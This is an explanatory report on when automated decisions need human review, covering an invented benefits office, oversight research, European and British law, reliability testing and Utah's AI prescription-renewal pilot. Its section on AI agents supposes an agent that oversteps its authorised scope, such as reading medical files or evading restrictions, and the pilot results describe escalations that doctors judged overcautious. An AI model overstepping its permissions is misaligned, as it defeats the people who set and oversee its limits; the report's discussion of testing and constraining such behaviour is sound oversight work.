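| Person who counts shared evidence twice | 1/6 + (2 × 0.6 × 3) / 6² | 0.267 |

The 1.04 is the precision the machine's advice adds to the person's own information. It equals (1 − overlap)² divided by (1/machine precision − overlap²/person precision), which here is 0.4² / (1/3 − 0.6²/2).

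The person who double-counts adds 1, 2 and 3 and believes she has 6 units of information, so she expects a squared error of 1/6, or 0.167. But she already knew 1.8 of the machine's 3 units, so her actual error is 0.267, which is lower than hers would be alone but higher than the machine's. The second part of the calculation in the last row is the penalty for this overlap.

If she learned to allow for the overlap, her error would fall to 0.247, only about 1% below the machine's 0.250, which may not justify her salary. She can't add much because she has only 0.2 units of information that the machine lacks. If the overlap were 0.2 instead of 0.6, even a person who double-counted would have an error of 0.200, well below the machine's. So an office might gain more by having officers call applicants for missing facts than by training them to interpret the machine's output.

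The best arrangement also depends on how precise the machine is. With an overlap of 0.6, advice from a machine with a precision below 0.6 makes the double-counting person do worse than she would alone. At precisions between 0.6 and about 2.6, she and the machine do better together than either does alone. Above about 2.6, the machine does better alone. If the overlap is more than about 0.83, the combination is never best. Amin and colleagues conclude that if machines keep improving and people don't get better at using their advice, the machine alone will eventually be more accurate.

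This conclusion assumes that errors follow a bell curve centred on zero and that the person knows exactly how reliable she and the machine are. In the model, her only mistake is to ignore the overlap, whereas the radiologists also gave the AI too little weight. The model also assumes that the overlap stays roughly the same as machines improve, which would not be true if the machine gained access to a new set of records. Amin and colleagues have not measured the overlap in real workplaces, so the figures illustrate the mechanism but do not predict what a particular office would find.

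### Reviewing the benefits machine

Suppose the invented benefits office has its officers review every decision before the letter goes out. Without them, the machine would wrongly refuse 420 of the 3,000 eligible applicants and rightly approve the other 2,580. The reviewers correct 126 of the 420 wrongful refusals, or 30%. But they also overturn 155 of the 2,580 right grants, or 6%, perhaps because a letter seems evasive or a payslip looks odd. Wrongful refusals therefore rise to 449:

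420 − 126 + 155 = 449

This is still much better than the 600 that officers would wrongly refuse without the machine. As in the meta-analysis, people and the machine together do better than people alone but not better than the machine alone. Managers who count only the 126 corrections will think the review is a success.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) shows mathematically that a combination can beat both its members only if they correct enough of each other's errors. For eligible applicants in the invented office, the reviewers have to correct more wrongful refusals than they create. They correct 126, so they must overturn fewer than 126 of the 2,580 right grants, or 4.9%.

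That limit gets tighter as the machine improves. If the machine wrongly refused only 100 eligible people and reviewers still corrected 30% of those refusals, the reviewers would do more harm than good if they also overturned just over 1% of the correct grants. People may also be less willing to correct a machine that is much better than they are. Campagner and colleagues found signs of this in seven clinical case studies and call it the "dominance trap". They also found that people and the AI together could do better than either alone, despite some blind trust in the AI, provided that the two tended to make different errors.

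The reviewers might also stop some of the machine's 840 wrongful grants. If a wrongful refusal is five times as bad as a wrongful grant, the reviewers would have to prevent 145 wrongful grants to make up for the 29 extra wrongful refusals, and more to justify the cost of their time.

Reviewing only the refusals would avoid the 155 overturned grants. If the reviewers still corrected 126 wrongful refusals, 294 would remain. However, they would also see 6,160 people whom the machine had rightly refused, and if they approved 6% of them, they would create about 370 wrongful grants. The review would be worth doing if a wrongful refusal counted five times as much as a wrongful grant, because it would prevent 630 points of harm and cause 370, but not if both errors counted equally.

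The office could also divide the cases between officers and the machine instead of having officers check the machine. The machine does worse than the officers on applicants with irregular work histories. If officers alone decided those cases, they would wrongly refuse 60 applicants, and the machine would wrongly refuse 270 of the rest, for a total of 330. That is fewer than with the machine alone or with officers reviewing everything, but the office would need a reliable way to identify irregular work histories before assigning cases.

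### Why reliable machines are hard to supervise

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions drivers who followed their navigation systems into rivers and students who followed a robot away from the fire exits in a simulated emergency. In an experiment at Volvo, almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road.

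Zerilli and colleagues, who made the double-standard argument about explanations, also describe why people can find it hard to supervise machines. A calculation may be too fast or complex for a supervisor to check. Even a motivated person can't watch closely for rare faults for more than about half an hour. Supervisors may stop checking because the machine is usually right, and their own skills fade when they no longer use them. Experts have these problems too, and training does little to stop people from trusting a reliable machine too much.

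According to Zerilli and colleagues, the danger is greatest when a machine is reliable enough that people trust it but still makes serious mistakes. People stay alert when a machine is often wrong, and some machines, such as a car's automatic gearbox, are so reliable that it hardly matters whether anyone checks them. For important decisions between these extremes, Zerilli and colleagues recommend waiting for a better machine or dividing the work so that people have a real task of their own and don't interfere with the machine's part.

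They describe the safe level of reliability as both "near perfect" and "better than human", which are very different standards. The benefits machine meets the second standard on wrongful refusals but not the first. Whether the office should accept its decisions without review depends on whether the review would prevent more harm than it caused. Meeting the "better than human" standard doesn't settle that, because a good reviewer could still prevent some of the 420 wrongful refusals.

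An office can test whether its reviewers are paying attention by planting known errors among ordinary files. Reviewers who catch 90% of them are probably checking, but if they catch only 10%, the review mostly adds delay. The planted errors should resemble the machine's real ones, since an obvious mistake is easier to catch than a missing month of income. Reviewers may also need to decide some cases regularly without the machine to keep up their skills, as airline pilots do by sometimes flying by hand.

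Effective oversight takes more than attention. Chiodo and colleagues cite four conditions for it: the overseer must understand the system, have the self-control to act on her judgement, have the power to intervene, and want what the oversight is meant to achieve. They also list workplace problems that can make her fail, such as too little time or a badly designed screen. An officer with 12 minutes per file, a daily target and a manager who questions every override may fail even if she knows the rules perfectly.

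### Who takes the blame

A reviewer may also follow a machine to protect herself. Judges in Kentucky already saw each defendant's predicted risk. In June 2011, they also began receiving a recommendation not to set money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) uses this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. The predictions stayed the same, so the recommendation gave judges no new information about a defendant's risk, but Albright estimates that it increased lenient decisions by 30–40% among defendants near the cut-off.

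Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame judges faced for mistakes. If a released defendant committed a violent crime, a judge who had followed the recommendation could share the blame with the legislature that had adopted the policy, while one who had ignored it would bear the blame alone. Among defendants with identical scores, Black defendants benefited less than white defendants, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation.

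Closer public scrutiny may not improve decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but misconduct rates hardly changed. An officer in the benefits office, under similar pressure, might confirm refusals she doubts because agreeing with the machine is easier to defend.

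Agreeing with the machine may not protect the officer, though, if the whole system fails. In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. As quoted by The Straits Times, she wrote that the human may become a component that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities when the overall system malfunctions". In the invented office, an officer who signed a disastrous refusal would be easier to identify than the managers who gave her 12 minutes or the builders who left seasonal workers out of the tests.

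Chiodo and colleagues warn that this can leave a faulty system in use because the institution has someone to blame. They also describe a trade-off between explaining a result and assigning responsibility for it. If an officer and a machine work through a case together, the record shows more of how they reached the result, but it is harder to tell who made a mistake. If the officer only signs at the end, responsibility is clear on paper, but she had little control over the result.

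In 2022, the researcher Ben Green made a broader criticism of policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people often can't do what these policies expect, and that the promise of oversight helps agencies justify algorithms they shouldn't be using. He proposed that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they show that its use is appropriate and that evidence supports their proposed oversight, and then submit the case to public review. The invented office would fail that test if it promised that officers would catch wrongful refusals, because in its own trial the officers created more wrongful refusals than they corrected.

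### What a person can still add

People can still contribute. The best 10% of judges beat the algorithm, and the radiologists improved when they had information that the AI lacked. Psychologists call one version of this the "broken leg" case. A formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every Friday, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Similarly, a benefits officer might learn by phone that an applicant's employer has closed and the payslips in the file are out of date. But people tend to think they have found such exceptions too often, so the office has to check whether the exceptions its officers make are usually right.

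Mercy is harder to evaluate. If the office measures accuracy by the written rule, it will count waiving a deadline for a grieving applicant as a wrongful grant. A study of errors can therefore make a humane reviewer look worse than an indifferent one. An office that wants its officers to show mercy should record those decisions separately, because otherwise it can't tell compassion from favouritism.

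Some arguments for a human role don't depend on accuracy. *Justice by Algorithm* argues that condemning an offender is a valuable part of criminal sentencing, and that algorithms threaten this value even if they only advise the judge. The paper calls for strict limits on the design of these algorithms, even if they perform as well as human decision-makers, and for "meaningful public control" in sentencing. On this view, better forecasts would not justify letting a machine decide the sentence. The argument has less force for a routine benefits decision, which isn't meant to condemn anyone.

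Officers can also hear appeals instead of reviewing every case. They then spend their time on applicants who think the machine was wrong, and they often get new information, because the applicants explain what the file left out. But appeals help only applicants who file them, so an office that relies on appeals also has to look for mistakes among people who never complain.

Accountability doesn't require a person to approve each case. A senior official can answer publicly for the machine's error rates, the weight given to each kind of error, and the decision to keep using it. This puts responsibility on someone with the power to change the system. But an applicant may want to speak to someone who can change her result, and an official who answers only for the system's overall performance can't offer her that.

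### What the law says about human intervention

European law does not require a person to approve every automated decision. Article 22 of the GDPR protects people against decisions based solely on automated processing, but it makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that provides suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision, though the intervention can come after the machine has decided.

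Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add a person who does very little. The EU's Court of Justice limited this way of avoiding the rule in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a contract. An organisation therefore can't count on avoiding Article 22 just because an employee at another company formally makes the final decision.

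Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each result. These duties are now due to apply from December 2027 for high-risk uses such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits.

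Chiodo and colleagues object that both articles oversimplify human involvement and ignore the differences between ways of combining people and machines. The law can require an office to give an officer a stop button and the authority to use it, but that officer may still make the results worse. An office therefore needs to test its human review as well as its machine.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the country's version of Article 22 by letting organisations make significant decisions solely by automated means in more circumstances. A decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data such as health records, so decisions about a disability benefit could fall under stricter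 rules than decisions about a benefit that depends only on income.

In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed rewriting Article 22. The new wording would let an organisation treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This proposal is separate from the change to the AI Act's timetable and needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states, so a lender can rely on it only if it has become law. It would make little difference to a benefits office, which doesn't normally decide claims under a contract and would still need a law authorising its machine to decide alone.

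## Setting the technical conditions for deciding without review

When nobody reviews a case before the decision takes effect, an office needs some other reason to trust the result. If the system is opaque, the office can't follow the calculation, so it has to rely on evidence that the system is usually right about cases of this kind. Philosophers disagree about how much such evidence can justify.

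### Whether reliability can replace understanding

The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In his example, a reliable espresso machine that made a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, and people can expect this without knowing how the machine works.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, apply this idea to computer simulations, which can run through more steps than any person could check. They argue that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if it is a reliable process, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They call this view computational reliabilism. Unlike Goldman, they expect anyone who calls a method reliable to give reasons, and they list four sources of such reasons:

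- verification and validation, which check that the program carries out the intended mathematics and that its results match the real world
- robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models reach the same result
- a history of successes and failures
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic

Each source has to be reliable too, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

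The theory fits simulations better than it fits machines that learn from past cases. A weather simulation solves equations that scientists already accept, so engineers can check the program against them. The invented benefits office has no such equations for its machine. Grote, Genin and Sullivan point out in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that no widely accepted theory explains why deep neural networks, the models behind most recent AI, work as well as they do on new data. They add that a history of use and the trust of experts count for little in fields that have no settled standards for using these systems. Courts, for example, still disagree about how much weight to give a risk score.

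A more serious objection is that past reliability is weak evidence of how a system will handle new kinds of cases. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Its navigation software came from Ariane 4, where it had always worked. The new rocket flew differently, and its horizontal speed produced a number too large for the memory the software had reserved for it. Face recognition had a similar problem when people started wearing masks during the pandemic.

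Durán answers that a reliable system needs more than a good record. *Beyond transparency* (2025) defines reliability as a propensity to be right in most cases, and the Ariane 4 flights were evidence of that propensity only for rockets that flew like Ariane 4. Durán traces serious errors to evidence of reliability that was inadequate for the new conditions, of the wrong kind, or missing. As an example of missing evidence, he cites an American system that flagged a woman as a drug misuser because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Nobody had checked how the system handled such records.

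This answer defends the theory but helps an office less, because the office may not learn what evidence was missing until someone has been harmed. High accuracy on a test doesn't show that nothing is missing. Durán describes a system that supposedly identified criminals from their faces with about 95% accuracy, although its builders had given it no concept of criminality. Vandenburgh (2023) argues in *Machine Learning and Knowledge* that accurate models can fail to provide knowledge for this sort of reason. To provide knowledge, a model must also respond to the right features and stay accurate when circumstances change.

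Another proposal is to defer to whichever is more reliable when a person and a machine disagree. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) objects that which one is more reliable can depend on how broad a group of cases is used to compare them. The invented benefits machine is more reliable than the officers on eligible applicants as a whole, but less reliable on those with irregular work histories. For an applicant with three seasonal jobs, the narrower comparison is the relevant one.

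Proven reliability can justify acting on an output that nobody can explain, but only for the kinds of cases where it has been proven. An office should list those kinds of cases before it lets a machine decide alone. Reliability doesn't settle what explanation the office owes the people it refuses.

### The average person, a careful one or the best arrangement

An office also has to decide how reliable a system must be before it can act without review. Governments have considered this question most carefully for driverless cars. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) concluded that licensing such cars is justifiable only if they promise less harm than human driving, which it called a "positive balance of risks". If the balance is clearly positive, the commission said, some unavoidable risk is no reason to keep them off the road. It added that introducing them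 might be a moral duty if they could prevent enough harm, but it was wary of forcing people to use them.

Britain chose a stricter comparison. Section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write safety principles with two aims: that driverless vehicles be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that their use make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. Meeting one aim does not guarantee meeting the other. Cars that drive as well as a careful person could still make roads more dangerous if people used them instead of trains. Roads could also become safer with cars that drive only slightly better than average, even though those cars would not meet the first aim.

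The Department for Transport's June consultation on draft principles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), explains that the average driver is a lower standard than "careful and competent" because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought that even "careful and competent" was too low for a machine that never gets tired. The department replied that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that demanding one could delay cars that would save lives. It also proposed that the cars should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users, so fewer deaths among drivers would not justify more among cyclists.

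The same choice of benchmark could change the result in the invented benefits office. Suppose its most careful officers wrongly refuse 12% of eligible applicants, while officers in general wrongly refuse 20%.

| Invented way of deciding all 10,000 applications | Wrongful refusals a year |
|---|---|
| Officers in general | 600 |
| Officers as careful as the best | 360 |
| Machine alone | 420 |
| Officers decide irregular work histories, machine decides the rest | 330 |

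The machine alone does better than the officers in general, but worse than the careful ones and worse than sharing the work. An office that compared it only with its present staff would approve it and miss the better option. It makes more sense to compare the machine with the best arrangement the office could run with its money and staff. If the office can't hire or train enough careful officers, it can't get wrong refusals down to 360, and it shouldn't leave 600 people wrongly refused while it waits until it can.

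Comparing the machine with careful people is still useful where nobody can try out the alternatives, as with a new kind of car. It also gives the person affected a standard she can understand. She might accept that any careful officer could have made the same mistake, but she is unlikely to find comfort in hearing that the machine does better than officers who don't read the file.

### How many clean cases it takes

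Some errors are so harmful that an office wants them to be extremely rare. In the invented office, the machine might merge the records of two people with the same name and cut off a family's only income. If specialists check 250 of the machine's decisions and find no error of this kind, the true rate could still be well above zero.

If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no such error in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

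(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate. After 250 clean cases the bound is 3/250, or 1.2%, which would mean up to 120 such errors a year among 10,000 applications. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the office would need about 30,000 clean cases, or three years of applications. If it found one serious error, it would need about 47,000 cases in total.

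A case counts as clean only if somebody has checked it, so an absence of complaints isn't enough. The bound also applies only to the mix of cases in the sample. If 1,000 checked files contain no errors, the overall error rate is probably below 0.3%, but if only 30 of those files come from people with irregular work histories, the rate for that group could still be as high as 10%. The rule also assumes that errors occur independently. A test that runs from March to November will miss a fault that appears only when a form arrives on 29 February, however many files it includes.

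The British department decided against a numerical safety target partly because early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results. It also found it hard to choose a fair benchmark, since risk varies between types of road. *Automated vehicles* instead proposes using evidence from simulations, test tracks and real roads to judge whether a car behaves as a careful driver would, for example by anticipating hazards. This is practical, but it assumes that a car that behaves carefully in tests will also be safe in situations the testers didn't think of. An office could similarly write artificial files about rare situations, which would help it find faults but wouldn't show how often those faults occur.

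Repeated use can also spoil a test. Grote and colleagues explain that developers should use one set of cases to build a model and another, untouched set to measure it. Suppose the office tries 20 versions of its machine on the same 1,000 files and keeps the best. If all 20 have a true error rate of 12.6% and their errors are unrelated, the best will appear, by chance, to have a rate of about 10.6%. The office should test that version again on new files before believing the figure.

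### Letting the machine pass on what it is unsure about

A machine can decide the cases where its confidence is high and pass the rest to a person. This works only if the machine is more likely to be right when its confidence is higher.

To check the machine's calibration, the office can have specialists recheck 1,000 decisions that the machine made with 90% confidence. About 900 should be right. If only 800 are, the machine is overconfident, and the office can treat its "90%" as 80% from then on. But calibration isn't enough. Because 3,000 of the 10,000 applicants are eligible, a machine that gave every applicant a 30% chance of being eligible would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding who is eligible.

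Suppose the invented machine passes on the 1,500 applications it is least sure about. They include 600 from eligible people, 250 of whom it would have wrongly refused. The machine still wrongly refuses 420 − 250 = 170 people among the cases it keeps. If officers wrongly refuse 20% of the 600, that adds 120, and the total falls from 420 to 290:

420 − 250 + 120 = 290

The machine's uncertainty is useful here because it identifies cases the machine is more likely to get wrong. If the machine had referred 600 eligible applicants for review at random, only about 84 of its wrongful refusals would have been among them. Total wrongful refusals would then have been 420 − 84 + 120 = 456, compared with 420 if the machine had decided every case.

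The gain also depends on how well the officers decide the files passed to them. The officers' 20% is an average over all files, and these are difficult ones. If they wrongly refuse 250 of the 600, or about 42%, the gain vanishes. But they do have more time for each file. At 1,500 applications a year, or six a day, one officer could spend 80 minutes on each instead of 12. The office has to measure how officers do on the cases the machine actually passes on, counting wrongful grants as well as wrongful refusals. If officers wrongly grant 10% of the 900 ineligible applications, they will make 90 wrongful grants, so passing the files on reduces wrongful grants only if the machine would have made more than 90.

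Passing uncertain cases to officers can't catch errors that the machine makes with high confidence. Image-recognition systems have confidently labelled overturned school buses as snowploughs. If the benefits machine misreads seasonal work with the same confidence, those applicants will be among the 170. Where the office knows of such a weakness, it can send the affected cases to officers whatever the machine's confidence.

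Review also takes time, which an applicant may have but a passenger in a car doesn't. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving wanted cars designed so that they almost never need to hand control back to the driver abruptly. It also wanted them to reach a safe condition without human help in an emergency.

### Conformal prediction

The office still has to choose how unsure the machine must be before it passes a case on. Conformal prediction is a method for doing this that comes with a mathematical guarantee. In the invented office, it could work as follows:

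1. Specialists recheck 999 past applications that nobody used to build the machine.
2. For each file, the office takes the probability that the machine gave to the right answer and subtracts it from 1. If the applicant was eligible and the machine said 80%, the score is 0.2. High scores mean bad mistakes.
3. The office sorts the 999 scores from lowest to highest and finds the 950th. Suppose it is 0.7.
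4. For a new application, it keeps every answer that would score 0.7 or less, which means every answer to which the machine gives at least a 30% chance.
5. If one answer remains, the machine decides. If both remain, it passes the case on.

The system awards a grant to an applicant with a 90% chance of being eligible, because a 10% chance of "ineligible" is low enough to rule out. If the chance of being eligible is 60%, it can't rule out either answer, so it sends the application to an officer.

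The right answer is guaranteed to be among those kept at least 95% of the time. This is because, if the new file is like the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. The guarantee doesn't depend on the machine being accurate or calibrated. A poor machine just leaves both answers in more often and passes on more cases.

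The argument requires the new file to be like the old ones. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability, meaning that the files could have arrived in any order with equal probability. If a large employer closes or the law changes, the assumption and the guarantee both fail, and the method does not detect the failure. A court would have trouble even beginning to use the method, because it knows the right answers only for defendants it released, and they aren't like the ones it jailed.

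Even with the 95% guarantee, more than 5% of the machine's own decisions could be wrong. When both answers remain, one of them must be right, so every case the machine leaves undecided counts as a success. If it leaves 15% of cases undecided, all the failures fall in the other 85%, and up to 5/85 of its decisions, or 5.9%, could be wrong. The guarantee is also an average over everyone, so the error rate could be much higher for a small group.

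An office can fix some of this by ranking groups separately. If it sets the limit for dropping "eligible" using only the files of eligible people, the guarantee limits wrongful refusals to no more than 5% of eligible applicants on average, or 150 of the 3,000. It could do the same for eligible people with irregular work histories if it has enough of their rechecked files. However, the machine may then pass so many cases to human reviewers that it decides few itself.

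### Noticing that something has changed

All of this evidence describes the machine and its cases at the time of the test. The German commission wanted manufacturers to keep observing systems after delivery and to improve them where possible. The British Act provides for yearly reports on how driverless vehicles perform. A year is a long time to wait for such a report in a benefits office, but checking more often doesn't always show how a system is performing much sooner.

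Suppose specialists recheck 50 of the machine's refusals each month. The machine refuses 6,580 people a year, 420 of them wrongly, so about 3 of the 50 will be wrong. Now suppose the large employer closes and wrongful refusals rise to 660 a year. The specialists should then find about 5 a month, but an increase that small could easily be chance. After six months they would expect to have found 29 instead of 19, a fairly clear signal, but by then the machine would have wrongly refused about 120 extra people.

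Comparing the mix of applications would have revealed the closure much sooner, because the share of eligible applicants with irregular work histories would have risen from 10% to 30%. But only rechecking can catch the effect of a new income limit, and only if the specialists apply that limit themselves.

Checks are expensive, so it matters where an office spends them. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study this for surveys in which a language model predicts people's answers. When the unpredictability of each group is known, the best number of checks for a group is proportional to

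√(importance × remaining variance / cost per check)

The remaining variance measures how much people's answers still vary after the machine's prediction has been used as well as possible. For a yes-or-no error with rate r, the variance is r(1 − r). If the benefits machine is wrong in half of one group's cases and a tenth of another's, the square roots of the variances are 0.5 and 0.3. If the groups are equally important and a check costs the same in each, the office should make five checks in the first group for every three in the second.

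The gain from such a plan may be small. In a real survey, Ye and colleagues matched the accuracy of an even split with at most 4.5% fewer human answers. Their method also requires checked and unchecked cases to come from the same population. If the office rechecks only the people who appeal, the results may not hold for those who don't.

Monitoring won't necessarily reveal deliberate manipulation, so the office also needs adversarial testing, in which people try to fool the machine before applicants do. For cars, the German commission made protection against conceivable attacks a condition of use. But adversarial testing can't catch a trick that nobody on the team thinks of. The testers have a few weeks, while applicants and their advisers have years, so a clean result from these tests is much weaker evidence than one from a random sample of ordinary cases.

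### Approving the machine again after an update

A supplier may update the machine in response to a new law or a known fault, and the evidence about the old version then applies only partly to the new one. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* describes one result, "update opacity", in which users can't understand how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour. For example, an officer who has learned that the machine is unreliable about self-employed people may no longer be right after an update.

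An update can change which people are wrongly refused much more than it changes the total number of errors. Suppose an update to the invented machine cuts wrongful refusals from 420 to 400. It might have corrected 20 errors and made no new ones, or it might have corrected 160 and wrongly refused 140 eligible people whom the old version would have approved. The office should run both versions on the same files and have specialists review every case where the results differ.

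It should then approve the new version as if it were a new machine, using files that nobody has used to adjust it. For cars that keep learning while they drive, the German commission wanted the systems to meet the safety requirements before use and suggested that a neutral body keep a catalogue of scenarios for acceptance tests. A standard catalogue makes versions easy to compare, but developers can end up designing their systems to pass the scenarios in it.

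The office can't re-approve an update it doesn't know about, which is a risk when a supplier runs the language model on its own computers. The contract should lock the model version and require notice of any change, and the office can send the same 100 test files every night to check whether the answers have changed.

### Stopping the machine and putting harm right

Someone needs the authority to stop the machine, and the office should decide beforehand when to use that authority. Otherwise every bad month will seem to have an innocent explanation. The office might stop automatic refusals if specialists find more than 30 wrongful refusals in any 300 they recheck, or after a single merged record.

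The office also needs a way to handle applications while the machine is stopped. If it has kept only enough staff for the 1,500 applications a year that the machine passes on, they can handle only six of the 40 that arrive each day. After a month, about 700 people will be waiting. A manager who knows this will hesitate to stop the machine. One solution is a partial stop, in which the machine keeps granting clear cases and sends the refusals to officers, while the office makes emergency payments to people who have to wait.

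A stop can't catch an error that nobody has noticed, and it doesn't help people the machine has already refused. To be able to find those people, the office should store the facts the machine used in each case, the version that decided it and the result. When the office discovers a fault, it can then run the corrected machine on every file the fault might have affected and reopen the cases whose results change, without waiting for anyone to appeal.

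Back pay can make up for some of the harm, but it can't give a family back the home it lost, and a court can't give someone back three months spent in jail. The records also won't include people who didn't apply because a neighbour had been refused. The harder a mistake is to reverse, the stronger the evidence an institution needs before it lets a machine decide alone, and the better the case for a delay between the decision and its effect. The benefits office could continue payments for 30 days after a machine decides to end them, so people have time to object while they can still pay the rent.

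### Agents that can do more than decide

The benefits machine can only grant an application, refuse it or pass it on. An AI agent, which carries out tasks by taking a series of actions itself, could also search databases, write to employers and change records. It might decide every application correctly and still do something nobody had authorised, such as reading an applicant's medical file to settle a question about her rent. Measuring its error rate on applications wouldn't detect this, so staying within its authorised scope is a separate condition that needs its own test.

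An agent that decides applications better than an older one may also be better at finding ways around a restriction, so the office can't infer from higher accuracy that the agent will keep to its instructions. The test should use tasks like the office's own, including some that would be easier to finish by breaking a restriction, and someone has to check what the agent did as well as what it decided.

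Small risks also add up when an agent takes many actions. Suppose an agent in the invented office takes 50 actions per application, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going beyond its authority. If the office handles 10,000 applications a year, the agent would take 500,000 actions and overstep about 50 times. The rule of three is less useful here than it seems, because actions within one task depend on one another. An agent that misunderstands its job at the start may overstep ten times in a row, so the office should count tasks completed without overstepping rather than individual actions.

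Published measures of what agents can do often describe reliability too low for any office to accept. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about an hour. For an 80% success rate, the tasks had to be about 15 minutes long. Newer models can manage far longer tasks, and METR said in May 2026 that it couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours with its current tasks. A buyer who reads that an agent can do a day's work should ask how often it succeeds. Even an agent with an 80% success rate fails one time in five, and METR's figures don't measure whether the agent kept to its authority while finishing the task.

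An office can rely less on the agent's good behaviour by limiting what the agent can do. An agent whose account can't open medical files or make payments can't misuse them unless it finds a way around the restriction. A separate program can check each action against a list of permitted ones and keep a record that the agent can't edit. Under the British draft principles for cars, a vehicle should similarly drive itself only within the limits for which its makers designed it. Such controls can't catch an agent that misuses a permission it needs for its job. For example, an agent that has to write to employers to confirm wages can also tell them that an applicant has been ill.

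## Handing over in stages: medicines, eye screening and driverless cars

An institution can hand decisions to a machine in stages. At first a person approves every decision, then checks each one afterwards, and finally checks only a sample. Utah is trying this with AI systems that renew or prescribe medicines. Driverless taxis and AI systems that screen people with diabetes for eye disease have gone further, and already act without a person approving each decision first.

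### What Doctronic may do

The company Doctronic has an AI system that handles requests to renew prescriptions. A patient in Utah proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle or its label, and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in her health. The system compares her answers with clinical guidelines and checks her prescription against Surescripts, a national database. It then recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a doctor. The patient and the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

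State law reserves this work for licensed professionals, so Doctronic needed an exemption. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend a state rule for a limited trial if the regulator in charge of it agrees. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which all sides signed in October 2025, bars the system from starting a treatment, changing a dose or renewing a controlled substance. The system may renew only the drugs on an approved list of about 190.

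| Phase | Cases under the signed agreement | What doctors do |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Review each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Review every decision afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | Review 5–10% of renewals each month |

The machine would already decide alone in the second phase, because a check made after the prescription has gone out is an audit. State officials, however, have described only the third phase as semi-autonomous.

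### Counting to 250

Reports differ on what the first 250 counts. The signed agreement refers to patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, published when the pilot became public in January 2026, reported 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the pilot originally advanced after 250 prescriptions in total, but the office later changed this to 250 in each medication group. Each move from phase one to phase two also needs the office's approval.

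The change matters most for drugs that few patients take. Suppose blood thinners make up 2% of renewals, so that about five of the first 250 prescriptions are for them. Even if doctors found no dangerous mistakes in those five, the true rate of such mistakes could be as high as 45%. After 250 blood thinner renewals with no dangerous mistakes, that upper limit would fall to 1.2%. The new rule gives much better evidence about each group, though a group can still contain drugs with different risks.

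A second gap in the signed agreement is that it requires Doctronic to report how often doctors agree with its system but sets no minimum. A later pilot by Legion Health, which screens patients for suicidal thoughts and signs of mania, does set minimums. Doctors must agree with Legion's system in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

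### What the early figures measure

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results from the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the other 9%. They thought 69% of the escalations were appropriate and 31% were overcautious.

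For every 1,000 requests, that means about 720 recommended renewals, of which doctors would have held back 65. If the system had decided alone, those 65 prescriptions would have gone straight to a pharmacy. Doctors would also have considered about 87 of the 280 escalations unnecessary. The office welcomed this caution in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it.

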